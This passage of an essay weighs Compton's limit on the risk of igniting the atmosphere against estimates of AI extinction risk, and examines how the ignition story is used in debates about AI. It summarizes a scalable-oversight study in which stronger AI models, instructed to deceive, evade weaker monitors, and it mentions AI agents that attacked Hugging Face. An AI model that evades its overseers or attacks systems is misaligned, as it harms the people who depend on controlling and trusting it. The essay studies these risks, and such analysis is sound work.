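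The essay concludes that scientists usually want the limit to be extremely small, and that every limit it found is below the median estimate for AI. The second conclusion is right, but the first is weaker. Aaronson's 2 per cent is not extremely small, and Compton's limit is 150 times as high as the bound that the CERN physicists called safe, so these people had no common standard. The biologists may be a more useful precedent for AI, because they too had no theory from which to calculate the danger. They paused their work and drew up rules, and in 2007 Berg said that they had overestimated the risks but that caution had been sensible.

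### Tegmark's Compton constant

AI Impacts could compare Compton's limit only with people's guesses about AI. In 2025 Max Tegmark asked AI companies to replace such guesses with a calculated figure, the Compton constant. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines it as the probability that a superintelligence, a theoretical AI far more capable than people, will escape human control.

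They take the name from what they call an "apocryphal" story, in which Compton and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000. That is ten times Buck's figure. The Guardian's report on the paper, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), gives a figure that is too low, one in three million, which is 1/90 of the paper's.

The name is also slightly misleading, because the Compton constant is an estimate, whereas Compton's limit was a maximum. Neither the paper nor Tegmark's remarks to The Guardian give a value above which a company should stop, so a company could publish a Compton constant of 40 per cent and carry on.

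Tegmark told the newspaper that the companies "have to calculate the percentage" and that it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He thought that if several companies agreed on the result, this would create the "political will" for global safety rules.

He also said that he had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The paper estimates how often human control would fail under particular conditions, and does not give 90 per cent as the Compton constant. In those conditions, developers use a weaker AI that they trust to oversee a stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still, and oversight has to succeed at every step. The last AI in the chain is trying to evade its overseers. Its advantage over the first overseer is fixed, and is equivalent to that of a chess player who would beat an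 opponent in about ten games out of eleven.

Under those conditions, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of failure at between 48 and 91 per cent, depending on which of four simplified tests they used. The estimate was 86 per cent or more in three of the four, which is probably where Tegmark's figure comes from. A wider gap in ability generally made failure more likely.

The paper is more cautious than the interview. Engels and colleagues note that they instructed the AI models to act deceptively, whereas a more realistic test might train them to. They say that their method would estimate the real probability of losing control only after someone had applied it in more realistic settings, and that experts disagree widely about that probability. Losing control of an AI would also not necessarily mean extinction, since the AI might do a great deal of damage, or very little, without killing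 everyone. The 90 per cent figure is best read as a warning that one proposed safety method could easily fail.

Tegmark's request that companies publish their calculations is more useful than his number, because they would have to state their assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge. But agreement between companies would be weaker evidence than he suggests, because they could all reach the same answer by making the same untested assumptions.

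### Hubinger's ten per cent

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly backed a colleague who had resigned in protest. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent (0.1) is over 33,000 times Compton's limit of 0.000003. With 8.3 billion people alive, 10 per cent means 830 million expected deaths, compared with Compton's 7,000. The misquoted versions of the limit still give a large ratio, about 3,300 with the figure in Tegmark's paper and 300,000 with the one in The Guardian.

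| Whose figure | What it describes | Probability | Compared with Compton's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | Proposed limit for extinction, ignoring future generations | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | 3 billion times lower |
| CERN physicists | Upper bound for a collider disaster | 2 in 100 million | 150 times lower |
| Compton, according to Buck | Limit for stopping the bomb project | 3 in a million | the same |
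| Aaronson | Risk he might accept from AI | 2% | about 6,700 times higher |
| Median AI researcher | Estimate of extinction or something as bad | 5–10% | 17,000 to 33,000 times higher |
| Hubinger | Estimate of extinction within a decade | more than 10% | over 33,000 times higher |
| Tegmark | Estimate of an existential threat from highly advanced AI | 90% | 300,000 times higher |

The last column compares a limit for one project with risks per year, risks per decade and risks with no stated period. It also mixes risks people would accept with risks they expect.

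### One explosion and ten years of development

Buck's version of the limit applies to one event, "the atomic explosion", while Hubinger's estimate covers a decade of work by many companies. The longer period accounts for only a small part of the gap. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is still about 1 per cent a year, roughly 3,500 times Compton's limit. If every explosion carried a separate risk of three in a million, it would take about 35,000 explosions, or nearly ten a day for a decade, to reach 10 per cent.

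Engels and colleagues have a formula for risks that people run repeatedly. If control could fail on one occasion in every interval τ, and each occasion has the same probability p of permanent failure, the chance of still being in control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

They define the "control half-life" as the time at which this falls to one half. If p is three in a million, the half-life is about 231,000 intervals. If p is 10 per cent, it is fewer than seven. A modest risk therefore becomes a large one if companies keep taking it. Companies can reduce the total risk by taking it less often as well as by making each occasion safer.

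The formula treats each occasion as an independent risk, which fits neither case perfectly. The physicists were unsure about a fact of nature, so once Trinity had left the atmosphere intact, another bomb of the same kind posed almost no further risk of ignition. One harmless AI system is much weaker evidence about the next, because the next is more capable. In this respect, a single limit suited Compton's problem better than it would suit AI.

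AI developers could also object that they have not yet set off anything like the bomb. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. On this view, his estimate is more like the physicists' worry in 1942, before Bethe did his calculations, than like the odds on the morning of the test. The objection is fair for the systems people use now, but Hubinger was forecasting the next ten years, so his figure presumably already allows for the safety work he expects. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

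### A calculation and a personal judgement

Unlike the physicists, Hubinger offered no calculation, and GDN Online notes that he did not explain how AI would wipe people out. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

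She is right that nobody can usefully test an estimate like this. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent still expects humanity to be here in 2036, so our survival would not show that the estimate was wrong. But Compton's number has the same defect, since the success of the Trinity test did not show whether the chance of catastrophe had been above or below three in a million. Her objection works better against particular stories about how AI would kill everyone, because biologists or engineers can examine them.

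Some of the estimates also cover much more than Compton's limit did. In an interview quoted in a lecture at Gresham College (2023), Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilisation" at 10 to 25 per cent. He counted harm that people do with AI as well as failures of the AI itself, and did not limit the estimate to extinction. He also doubted that it was easy to put a number on the risk, and said that his own would "fluctuate all the time". Compton was talking about one physical reaction that would vaporise the earth. Amodei's estimate is far above Compton's limit, but the two cover such different outcomes that the ratio between them means very little.

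Comparing calculation with judgement is fairer than it looks, because Compton's limit had to cover the chance that the physicists had missed something. They had to judge that chance, much as Hubinger does, though they had far better theory to go on.

A bigger difficulty is that almost no judgement about AI could pass Compton's test. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about AI risk, has put the probability of catastrophe below 0.01 per cent, but that ceiling is still 33 times Compton's limit. People can rarely justify putting the risk of a new technology below the limit without a theory like the one Bethe had. AI might therefore fail the test because it is dangerous or merely because nobody understands it well enough.

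Someone who wants AI companies to stop can reasonably answer that this is what a limit is for, because Compton wanted the physicists to know that the bomb was safe before they built it. That answer supports the claim that AI developers have not met Compton's standard, but it doesn't show that AI is 33,000 times as dangerous as the Trinity test.

### A limit that nobody adopted

Describing the limit as what "the bomb's builders" would have tolerated treats one man's remark as a policy. Buck presents the limit as Compton's own, and there is no evidence that Oppenheimer or General Groves agreed to it or knew about it. If asked for a number, the other builders might have given very different ones, as the collider physicists did.

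AI companies have not adopted Hubinger's number either. He gave it as a personal view, and Samuel Marks, a colleague who supported the warning, said he was not speaking for Anthropic, as Fortune reports. The argument therefore compares a limit that one senior scientist recalled with one senior researcher's estimate, and it would be stronger if both figures were official.

Other technologies do have official standards. Engels and colleagues cite American requirements that aircraft have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour, and that nuclear reactors have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Compton's limit of three in a million looks lax by comparison. It equals the risk of eighteen minutes' flying at the aircraft rate, but he would have accepted that risk for the whole planet.

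Hubinger's estimate of about 1 per cent a year also fails the reactor standard. It is a hundred times the permitted rate of core damage, and core damage need not kill anyone. Critics of AI developers can therefore make their point with the reactor figure, which is a safer choice than Compton's because a regulator set it, while Compton's depends on a novelist's memory. The other difficulty remains, since engineers can estimate the chance of core damage from how the parts of a reactor fail, and AI researchers have no comparable method.

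### What each side thought would happen if it stopped

How much risk is worth taking depends on the alternative. AI Impacts emphasizes that Compton set his limit very low even though he thought stopping might let Hitler win the war. People who would lose less by stopping should presumably accept even less risk.

AI developers also say that they cannot simply stop. Axios describes their dilemma as a choice between slowing down and falling behind, and pressing ahead and perhaps losing control. Suppose a company puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent if it continues, and at 11 per cent if it stops and leaves the lead to a less careful rival. Continuing would lower the risk by one percentage point, but it would still exceed Compton's limit, which applies to the total risk regardless of what rivals would do.

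However, Compton could have made the same excuse. If an American bomb could ignite the air, so could a German one, and abandoning the American project would not have removed the danger. In Buck's account, he would have stopped regardless. His limit therefore looks stricter than AI developers' reasoning, but he never had to act on it, and nobody can know what he would have done if Bethe had reported a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition.

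The two sides also had different things to gain. Homeland Security Newswire points out that private companies are building AI, whereas the bomb was a wartime state programme. Commercial profit seems a worse reason than national survival for risking everyone's life. But many people hope that AI will bring cures and discoveries worth far more than the profits. Aaronson's 2 per cent shows how much such a hope can raise the risk a thoughtful person might accept, though his limit is still a fifth of Hubinger's estimate.

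The excuse about rivals is also much weaker for the industry as a whole than for a single company. Compton could not negotiate a joint halt with Germany during a war, but AI companies and their governments can at least try to negotiate one. Axios reports that the companies were close to begging for regulation or a global pause while they carried on at full speed.

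## The story as a false alarm or a distraction

Opponents of AI regulation use the ignition story to argue that fear of AI is a false alarm. They point out that Manhattan Project scientists worried about setting the air alight and it didn't happen, and they conclude that AI has prompted the same kind of scare as every other big invention. The distraction argument is that such a fear draws attention away from a danger that is certainly real, as worry about the atmosphere might have done with the bomb itself. Either argument can hold without the other, since a false alarm may take up only an afternoon's work, and a genuine danger can still distract people from a more urgent one.

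### "Exotic fears"

Peggy Noonan describes the false-alarm argument in "Sam Altman Is No Oppenheimer", a column about the head of OpenAI. In the text that Mint reprinted, she writes that opponents of federal regulation, whom she does not name, think the debate has reached its "exotic fears" stage. *The Wall Street Journal* published the column on 8 October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), a Chinese summary.

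Noonan's answer is mainly about how many people were worried. She writes that only a few of the bomb's scientists feared ignition, and that Oppenheimer overrode them after consulting others and reviewing their calculations. By contrast, she says, "all of AI's inventors and leaders" admit that AI may cause a physical disaster. "All" is too strong, since Yann LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01 per cent. The ignition fear would also have been wrong even if everyone at Los Alamos had shared it. The calculations are a better answer, but Noonan mentions them only in passing.

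Most of the worry about ignition disappeared soon after physicists looked into it, and Teller himself was quickly convinced. Many AI researchers, by contrast, are still worried after years of argument, which suggests at least that nobody has found an easy refutation.

Mookie Tenembaum makes a version of the false-alarm argument in Diario Las Américas, where he calls the ignition fear a precedent for recent prophecies that computers will exterminate humanity. But he also contrasts the mechanism Teller proposed, which could be checked, with vaguer fears about AI, and that difference undermines the precedent. If Bethe could refute Teller's fear only because it was so precise, the refutation gives little reason to dismiss fears that are too vague to refute.

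Tenembaum also argues that a machine, like a screwdriver, wants nothing, so it cannot set out to kill anyone. He expects the reply that a hydraulic press can cut off a hand without wanting to. He answers that harm without intent is an accident, and that an AI accident will look like Castle Bravo rather than a burning atmosphere. But a burning atmosphere would also have been an accident, and about the worst one possible, so a lack of intent does not limit the damage.

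### Judging an alarm by earlier ones

Other sceptics don't mention the ignition story and instead cite a longer record of failed predictions. James Lewis, in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include famine, overpopulation and peak oil, and he warns that laws based on exaggerated fear will stifle economies. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that a nuclear world war was coming and that nothing could prevent it. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, puts the historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions at "zero percent".

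How much a failed prediction shows depends partly on how confident it was. Morgenthau allowed no doubt, so every peaceful decade counts heavily against him. Someone who gives disaster a 10 per cent chance expects nothing to happen nine times out of ten. If ten unrelated alarms each deserved that 10 per cent, the chance that all ten would pass harmlessly is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about one in three. With 45 such alarms it falls below 1 per cent. A single failure, such as the ignition fear, is therefore very weak evidence about the next alarm, but a long run of failures would be good evidence that people who raise alarms of that kind exaggerate. Mueller jokes that if we are still here in ten years, AI alarmists can announce that they were 90 per cent right. He has a point about how little they risk by such a forecast.

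Counting predictions of extinction has a further problem, because anyone still alive to count would get Shermer's zero however dangerous the world was. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the same problem in the safety case for particle colliders. It matters much less for famines, wars and pandemics, because people survive them and keep records, so the sceptics' lists are most informative about disasters smaller than extinction.

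Those lists also depend on what counts as a false alarm. Lewis includes a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths, and objects that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. *On AI Doom*, an essay from spring 2026, uses the same pandemic as an example of a warning that people should have heeded. Experts had said for decades that the world was unprepared, and the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks against an estimated need of 3.5 billion. Someone who warns of a pandemic shortly before one arrives has hardly raised a false alarm, even if the predicted death toll is too high. Mueller's list includes a similar case, a British prime minister's warning after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Civilisation survived the Second World War, but tens of millions of people were killed.

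*On AI Doom* rejects the false-alarm argument. It accepts that if every generation had expected the end of the world for apparently good reasons, it would be rational to discount our own fears too, but it finds few fears of that kind in the historical record.

| Alarm | Who took it seriously | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Some of the bomb's own physicists | They calculated that it would not happen |
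| Nuclear war | Experts and the public | It has not happened so far, with the help of much diplomacy |
| Recombinant DNA | The biologists doing the work, though not as a threat of extinction | They paused, then resumed under safety rules |
| The millennium bug | Engineers, and a public that the media had frightened | Repairs cost an estimated $300–600 billion |
| Black holes from colliders | Mostly the public | The colliders did no harm |

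The essay concludes that only nuclear weapons have caused a fear as lasting and as common among experts as the fear of AI. Nuclear weapons are a poor reason to relax about AI, because people worked hard to prevent a nuclear war and still came close to one a couple of times. Near misses like these are useful evidence because people survive to observe them. Atmospheric ignition had no near misses, and later measurements only widened the margin of safety.

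The narrower list in *On AI Doom* has only one case, though a closely similar one, while the sceptics' longer list consists mostly of alarms that don't resemble the one about AI, so neither can give a reliable probability. Both lists also include alarms that may not have come true because people acted on them, as with the millennium bug. Mueller himself agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". Cases where people did prevent the harm are an argument for taking precautions.

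Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) also uses a record of failed alarms to help explain why people believe in them. It argues that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply, but accepts that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately. The ignition fear is a poor example of a popular panic, however, because it began among a handful of physicists working in secret.

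Lewis and Tenembaum go further and suspect that fear of AI is good for business. Lewis writes that companies use it to get attention, and Tenembaum predicts that the published percentages will rise before each fundraising round and fall afterwards. That would be a good reason to trust a company's warnings less, but a warning can be profitable and still be true. A profit motive also does not explain why a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger in September 2026.

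### Settled by calculation

The theorists did not need the Trinity test to learn that the fear of igniting the atmosphere was mistaken. Bethe made his estimate about three years before the test, and Inside Science reports that physicists already knew ignition was impossible by the time Fermi joked about bets. "Knew" may be slightly too strong for some of them, given what Hawkins told Ellsberg.

The episode supports dropping a fear once someone has shown that it is wrong, but not merely because earlier fears were wrong. If Oppenheimer had dismissed the danger for that second reason in 1942, he would not have gone to see Compton, and Bethe might never have done the calculation that sceptics now rely on.

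This reply also limits what anyone can infer about AI. Ignition is one of the best-established false alarms in history because physicists can explain exactly why it was false, but their explanation concerns radiation from hot air and doesn't apply to software. The demand for better evidence that Homeland Security Newswire published in September 2026 makes better use of the story than the false-alarm argument does, because it calls for an investigation. Sceptics can fairly answer that a fear may be groundless even if nobody can yet prove it, but they need arguments about AI to show that fears about AI are groundless.

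### Cegłowski's opening

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, offered many such arguments in a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). It still has admirers, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) drew new attention to it that June. Cegłowski was arguing against Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warns that a machine as intelligent as a person might rapidly redesign itself into something far more intelligent and destroy humanity in pursuit of its goals.

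Cegłowski begins with the ignition story. He correctly says that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus and release 17.7 MeV, the figure used in LA-602. When he calls nitrogen "not energetically stable", he means that fusing it would release energy, not that ordinary nitrogen is radioactive. He wrongly has someone raise the question in 1945, as physicists prepare the test, which makes three years of work look like a last-minute check.

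He also says that the fireball would be hotter than any event in the Earth's history. That is probably true for a large amount of matter. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a technical reference text, puts the highest temperature of a fission bomb's remains at several tens of millions of degrees. But the margin in LA-602 was smallest at more than 100 billion degrees, which is thousands of times hotter. A listener who hears only about the record temperature will think that the bomb came much closer to igniting the air than it did.

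Cegłowski says the physicists found a satisfactory margin of safety, and jokes that "since we're all attending this conference today, we know they were right". But the audience would also have been there if the physicists had taken a one in ten risk of igniting the atmosphere and been lucky. He adds that they were confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were "fairly well understood". That is true of the electrical forces between nuclei, but not of how readily nitrogen fuses, which nobody had measured.

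Cegłowski then turns to AI and the risk of another "runaway reaction". The comparison is useful because a fire in the air can spread only if each region gains more energy than it loses, and a machine can keep improving itself only if each improvement makes the next one possible. Several of his objections are reasons why self-improvement might stall. A surgeon cannot become a genius by operating on the part of the brain that does surgery, because brains are too interconnected, and the same may be true of AI. A new AI would have to learn from people and the world, partly at human speed. Even brilliant chip designers would need centuries to make chips on a desert island, because their ability depends on the rest of civilisation.

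These objections are sensible but not quantitative, so they cannot show whether such a process would stop early or late. Some are also out of date. In 2016 Cegłowski could say that the only way to improve an AI system was to retrain it on more data. By 2026, as *On AI Doom* points out, coding agents could often run AI experiments from start to finish, so AI systems were already helping to improve their successors.

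The opening also creates a difficulty for Cegłowski. He says the physicists could trust their prediction because they understood the laws involved, but he thinks our understanding of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. If so, nobody can calculate the risk from AI as Bethe calculated the risk of igniting the air. Cegłowski takes this as a reason to distrust predictions of disaster, and calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it is fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time. That is fair criticism of a detailed scenario, since a long chain of guesses probably goes wrong somewhere, but a prediction that AI will be safe relies on the same poor understanding.

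Cegłowski also looks at AI fears from the outside. If visitors in strange robes persuade you that a UFO is coming, he says, you should remember the robes, however good their arguments seem. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, Gray (2017) takes him to be urging scepticism about the assumptions behind these fears and double scepticism about the extreme claims and policies that follow from them. The ignition story is an awkward introduction to this advice. Teller's idea also sounded outlandish, and he was already promoting a far bigger bomb than anyone knew how to build, yet Cegłowski calls the idea "a legitimate concern", and the physicists dealt with it by examining the argument.

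He also describes the atomic scientists inconsistently. At the beginning of the talk they find a satisfactory margin of safety, but later he treats them as gamblers. He jokes about a billionaire who thinks we live in a computer simulation and wants to hack it, and calls this far more irresponsible than "the atomic scientists who risked blowing up the atmosphere".

### Forgetting the bomb

Cegłowski ends by arguing that worrying about superintelligence is a distraction. He compares it to "those Alamogordo scientists" (Alamogordo is a town near the test site) thinking only about the atmosphere and forgetting that they were also making nuclear weapons. He thinks people are neglecting problems such as surveillance, the use of machine learning to exploit people, and carelessness that introduces immoral behaviour into automated systems.

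The ignition question did not distract the real physicists. Bethe's first check took him a day or so, and Konopinski and a few colleagues did much of the later work while everyone else worked on the bomb. Teller, who had raised the worry, wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the danger of the Super lay not "in physical nature but in human behavior". He was arguing for the weapon at the time, so seeing the danger did not make him cautious, but the ignition calculations were not the reason.

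The physicists could work out whether the bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and then return to other work, but if nobody can answer the question about AI, it might occupy talented people for decades. Cegłowski quotes a warning that if everybody contemplates the infinite "instead of fixing the drains", many people will die of cholera.

How much attention a danger deserves still depends on how likely it is. If Bethe had found a one in ten chance of ignition, the physicists would have been right to think about little else, because a burning atmosphere would have left nobody to protect from nuclear weapons. Cegłowski accepts this reasoning when he says that, in the superintelligence scenario, social and economic problems would be "the least of our worries". His distraction argument should therefore persuade only people who already think the scenario very unlikely.

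The distraction argument also depends on the assumption that work on one danger comes at the expense of the other. That can happen when money and talent are short, but some work addresses both. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were an immediate security problem and also evidence about whether companies can control their systems. Learning to contain such agents helps with both.

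Writers who consider the fear of extinction a distraction disagree about what it distracts from. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another. Tenembaum shares that concern and also expects trouble from a minor assumption proving wrong, as the one about lithium-7 did at Castle Bravo. Lewis thinks the real problem is how to share the wealth and leisure that automation will bring. He dismisses the dozens of norms for responsible AI as unnecessary at best, although many of them address the carelessness and exploitation that Cegłowski wanted people to worry about.

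## The story as a portrait of builders who went ahead

Bill Joy used the ignition story in 2000 to argue that people who build a dangerous technology tend to keep going. His *Wired* essay asked scientists to give up some work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and used the Manhattan Project to show how hard it would be for them to stop. Joy writes that the physicists preparing the first test "proceeded despite a large number of possible dangers", and the first danger he names is a fire in the atmosphere.

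Sceptics who call the fear a false alarm rely on the fact that the atmosphere did not ignite. For Joy and later writers who tell the story his way, that outcome hardly matters, because the builders still took the risk. These writers are describing how the builders behaved when they saw a chance of killing everyone. Whether that description is fair depends on what the builders believed when they went ahead.

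### Momentum

The fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb drove the project at the start. Joy is struck by how "naturally" the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Soon afterward, Oppenheimer met some physicists who thought that perhaps they should stop. He argued for going on so that the United Nations, soon to be formed, would know about atomic weapons in advance. Joy finds this reason a bit strange and thinks it more likely that the project continued because it had built up momentum, with the test nearly at hand. He explains the bombing of Japan in a similar way, quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

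Joy feared that the builders of newer technologies would also go ahead despite the danger, with less to hold them back. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded knowledge, and governments ran the laboratories. But companies were developing robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines for profit, and he thought small groups would be able to misuse them. He also pointed out that a machine that copies itself can keep spreading, while a bomb explodes only once. Joy had spent his career building software, and he wondered whether he was now helping to make the tools for a technology that would replace the human species.

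Joy's case for momentum is fairly good, but the ignition story adds little to it. The physicists took up the question in 1942, when they had good reason to fear a German bomb, so momentum isn't needed to explain why they carried on then. By the spring of 1945, when that reason had gone, the theorists considered the question answered. Joy merges the two periods by presenting the worry as part of the preparations for Trinity, and he says a calculation left a three-in-a-million chance of disaster. His readers will picture people who no longer had their original reason for building the bomb and accepted that risk anyway.

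Joy adds that Oppenheimer was worried enough to arrange for a possible evacuation of south-west New Mexico. Evacuation could have protected people from fallout or an unexpectedly large blast, but not from a burning atmosphere. Joy also lists "the clear danger of starting a nuclear arms race", which supports his argument much better, because the project went ahead even though some of the scientists foresaw that danger and no calculation could rule it out.

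### Compton in *The Atlantic*, "near zero" in the cinema

Jacob Stern drew nearly the opposite portrait in *The Atlantic* in 2023. His essay centers on Compton's readiness to halt the bomb project if the air might catch fire, and it presents at least one of the builders as an example for AI developers to follow. Compton's memoir supports this account of him, but there is no evidence that the project's other leaders would have agreed.

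Far more people heard the story that July in Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*. On the eve of the test, after Fermi has taken bets on the end of the world, General Groves asks Oppenheimer whether "there's a chance that when we push that button, we destroy the world". SlashFilm's *Were Oppenheimer's Chances Of Igniting The Atmosphere Real?* gives the reply as "Chances are near zero." In the longer transcript on the website Movie Mistakes, Groves repeats "Near zero?", Oppenheimer asks what he wants from theory alone, and Groves answers that he would prefer zero.

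The real Groves, who ran the whole project, would not have needed to ask. *The one thing Oppenheimer gets wrong* (2023) points out that he would have known the theory behind Fermi's joke. Nolan also invented the scene in which Oppenheimer takes the problem to Albert Einstein instead of Compton. According to Greenberg and Tuquero (2023), in *MovieFact*, Nolan chose Einstein because audiences know who Einstein is. Griffith (2023), in *A Manhattan Project historian comments on ‘Oppenheimer’*, finds such a meeting implausible because the question was outside Einstein's field and discussing it with him would have been a big security breach.

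The change of timing matters more than either of these. Greenberg and Tuquero credit the film for accurately showing that Bethe did the calculations and rejected the danger. But Nolan brings the doubt back on the night of the test, so the question apparently remains open as the audience watches the countdown. A column in the Los Angeles Times (2023) objects to this and calls the physicists' fear a myth. "Myth" goes too far, because some of them were alarmed in 1942, but the complaint about the date is sound. Griffith also thought the film made too much of the debate. Other experts were happier with it. In American University's *What Does 'Oppenheimer' Get Wrong?* (2023), the nuclear policy scholar Sharon Weiner accepts that the chances were low but not zero.

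Writers disagree about where the film got the phrase "near zero". Inverse traces it to the odds in Pearl Buck's interview with Compton. Griffith attributes it to Bethe, and explains that nothing is ever exactly zero in quantum mechanics. Bethe seems the likelier source, since he remembered finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely", while Buck's figure was a limit on acceptable risk. "Near zero" is quite a fair statement of how sure a careful physicist could be. But in the film Groves takes it as the odds of a chance event, and most of the audience probably does too.

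Nolan said in interviews that Oppenheimer's team "couldn't entirely rule out" destroying the world, and that he could hardly imagine a more dramatic scene. The shooting script, Nolan (2023), in *Gadget*, opens with a caption about Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for mankind and suffered for it forever. In the last scene, Oppenheimer reminds Einstein of their old worry about a chain reaction that would destroy the entire world and says, "I believe we did," meaning the arms race. In an interview published by the NZ Herald, Nolan said that if his worst fears are true, Oppenheimer will be "the man who destroyed the world".

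The accusation in the ending is therefore different from the one in the countdown scene, where the builders take a chance with the atmosphere. By the end, they have turned out to be right about the atmosphere but have started something else that they can't stop.

Viewers soon applied the film to AI, sometimes changing its details. The blog post *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) summarizes the scene as Oppenheimer telling Groves that Compton's calculations put the chance below three in a million, and that this was acceptable. But Compton does not appear in the film, and Oppenheimer's answer does not include that number. The reviewer has probably confused the film with Buck's article, perhaps because Tegmark's proposal for a Compton constant had put Compton back in the news that month.

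### What the heads of the laboratories have said

Several people who run AI companies have compared the dangers of AI with those of nuclear weapons without mentioning the atmosphere or the Trinity test. In September 2026 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, referred back to his 2014 post saying that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to the Colorado television station Denver7. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed a 2023 statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

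Altman has also talked about the Manhattan Project itself. In the column that Mint reprinted, Peggy Noonan writes that he enjoys the comparison. When the editor of *Vanity Fair* brought up Oppenheimer in October 2026, Altman called the invention of AI "a collective effort" by a fairly small number of brilliant scientists and engineers. He was making a general comparison about who deserves the credit and did not mention a risk of destroying the world.

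Another question in the same interview came closer to Nolan's scene. The editor asked Altman whether he would press a big red button that would make OpenAI and all its competitors pause until they were safe. By Noonan's account, the only clear part of his answer was that they would need "things like antitrust exemptions" before such discussions could begin. She considers this a lawyer's evasion. He may have had a real obstacle in mind, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can break competition law. But the hypothetical button would stop everyone at once, so he could have said whether he wanted to press it before raising the legal obstacles to a real pause.

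People in AI don't always use the ignition story when they describe builders who go ahead. Fortune (2025) quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the chief executives racing to build human-level AI had themselves stated that whoever won would have a significant probability of causing human extinction.

By 2026 some of the builders were almost as blunt. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his remark less than a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model than its predecessors. His wording left room to continue a little longer, as OpenAI was doing.

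### Alex Zhao and the race with China

One OpenAI researcher did retell the ignition story that summer. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They added that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people had signed by the following day, including Amodei and Pachocki.

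Signatories could add personal comments, and *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the day of publication, contains dozens of them. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", which refers to the chain reaction in the bomb rather than a fire in the atmosphere. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, writes that the bomb's builders feared setting fire to all the oxygen in the air but "chose to run a test detonation anyways".

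Zhao was making an argument about China. He thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily, and that a geopolitical arms race was the much larger threat. He feared that people in such a race would take "terribly excessive safety risks" and release AI systems without proper safeguards. That might destroy key infrastructure or lead to "the general disempowerment of humanity", by which he presumably meant people losing control of their future to machines.

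His mention of oxygen instead of nitrogen is a harmless slip. The word "anyways" is a bigger problem, because it implies that the question was still open when the project decided to test, and that competition made the physicists accept the risk. But Germany, the rival they had feared, had surrendered two months before Trinity. The government was no longer racing another country to build a bomb, though Noonan points out that it was still in a hurry because it hoped to end the war without invading Japan.

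The physicists did believe they were in a race when Teller raised the question in 1942. If competition makes people ignore danger, it should have done so then. Instead, Oppenheimer went to see Compton, and Bethe did his calculation. Compton later wrote that even a Nazi victory would have been better than taking the chance. So the episode is closer to a counterexample to Zhao's argument than an illustration of it.

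A reply on an internet forum soon afterwards disputed Zhao's history. The writer accepted that the physicists knew of the possibility, but called it entirely false that they had tested the bomb without knowing whether everyone would die. Most of the reply explains the calculation in LA-602, in which the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. The writer suggests that AI researchers should do the same.

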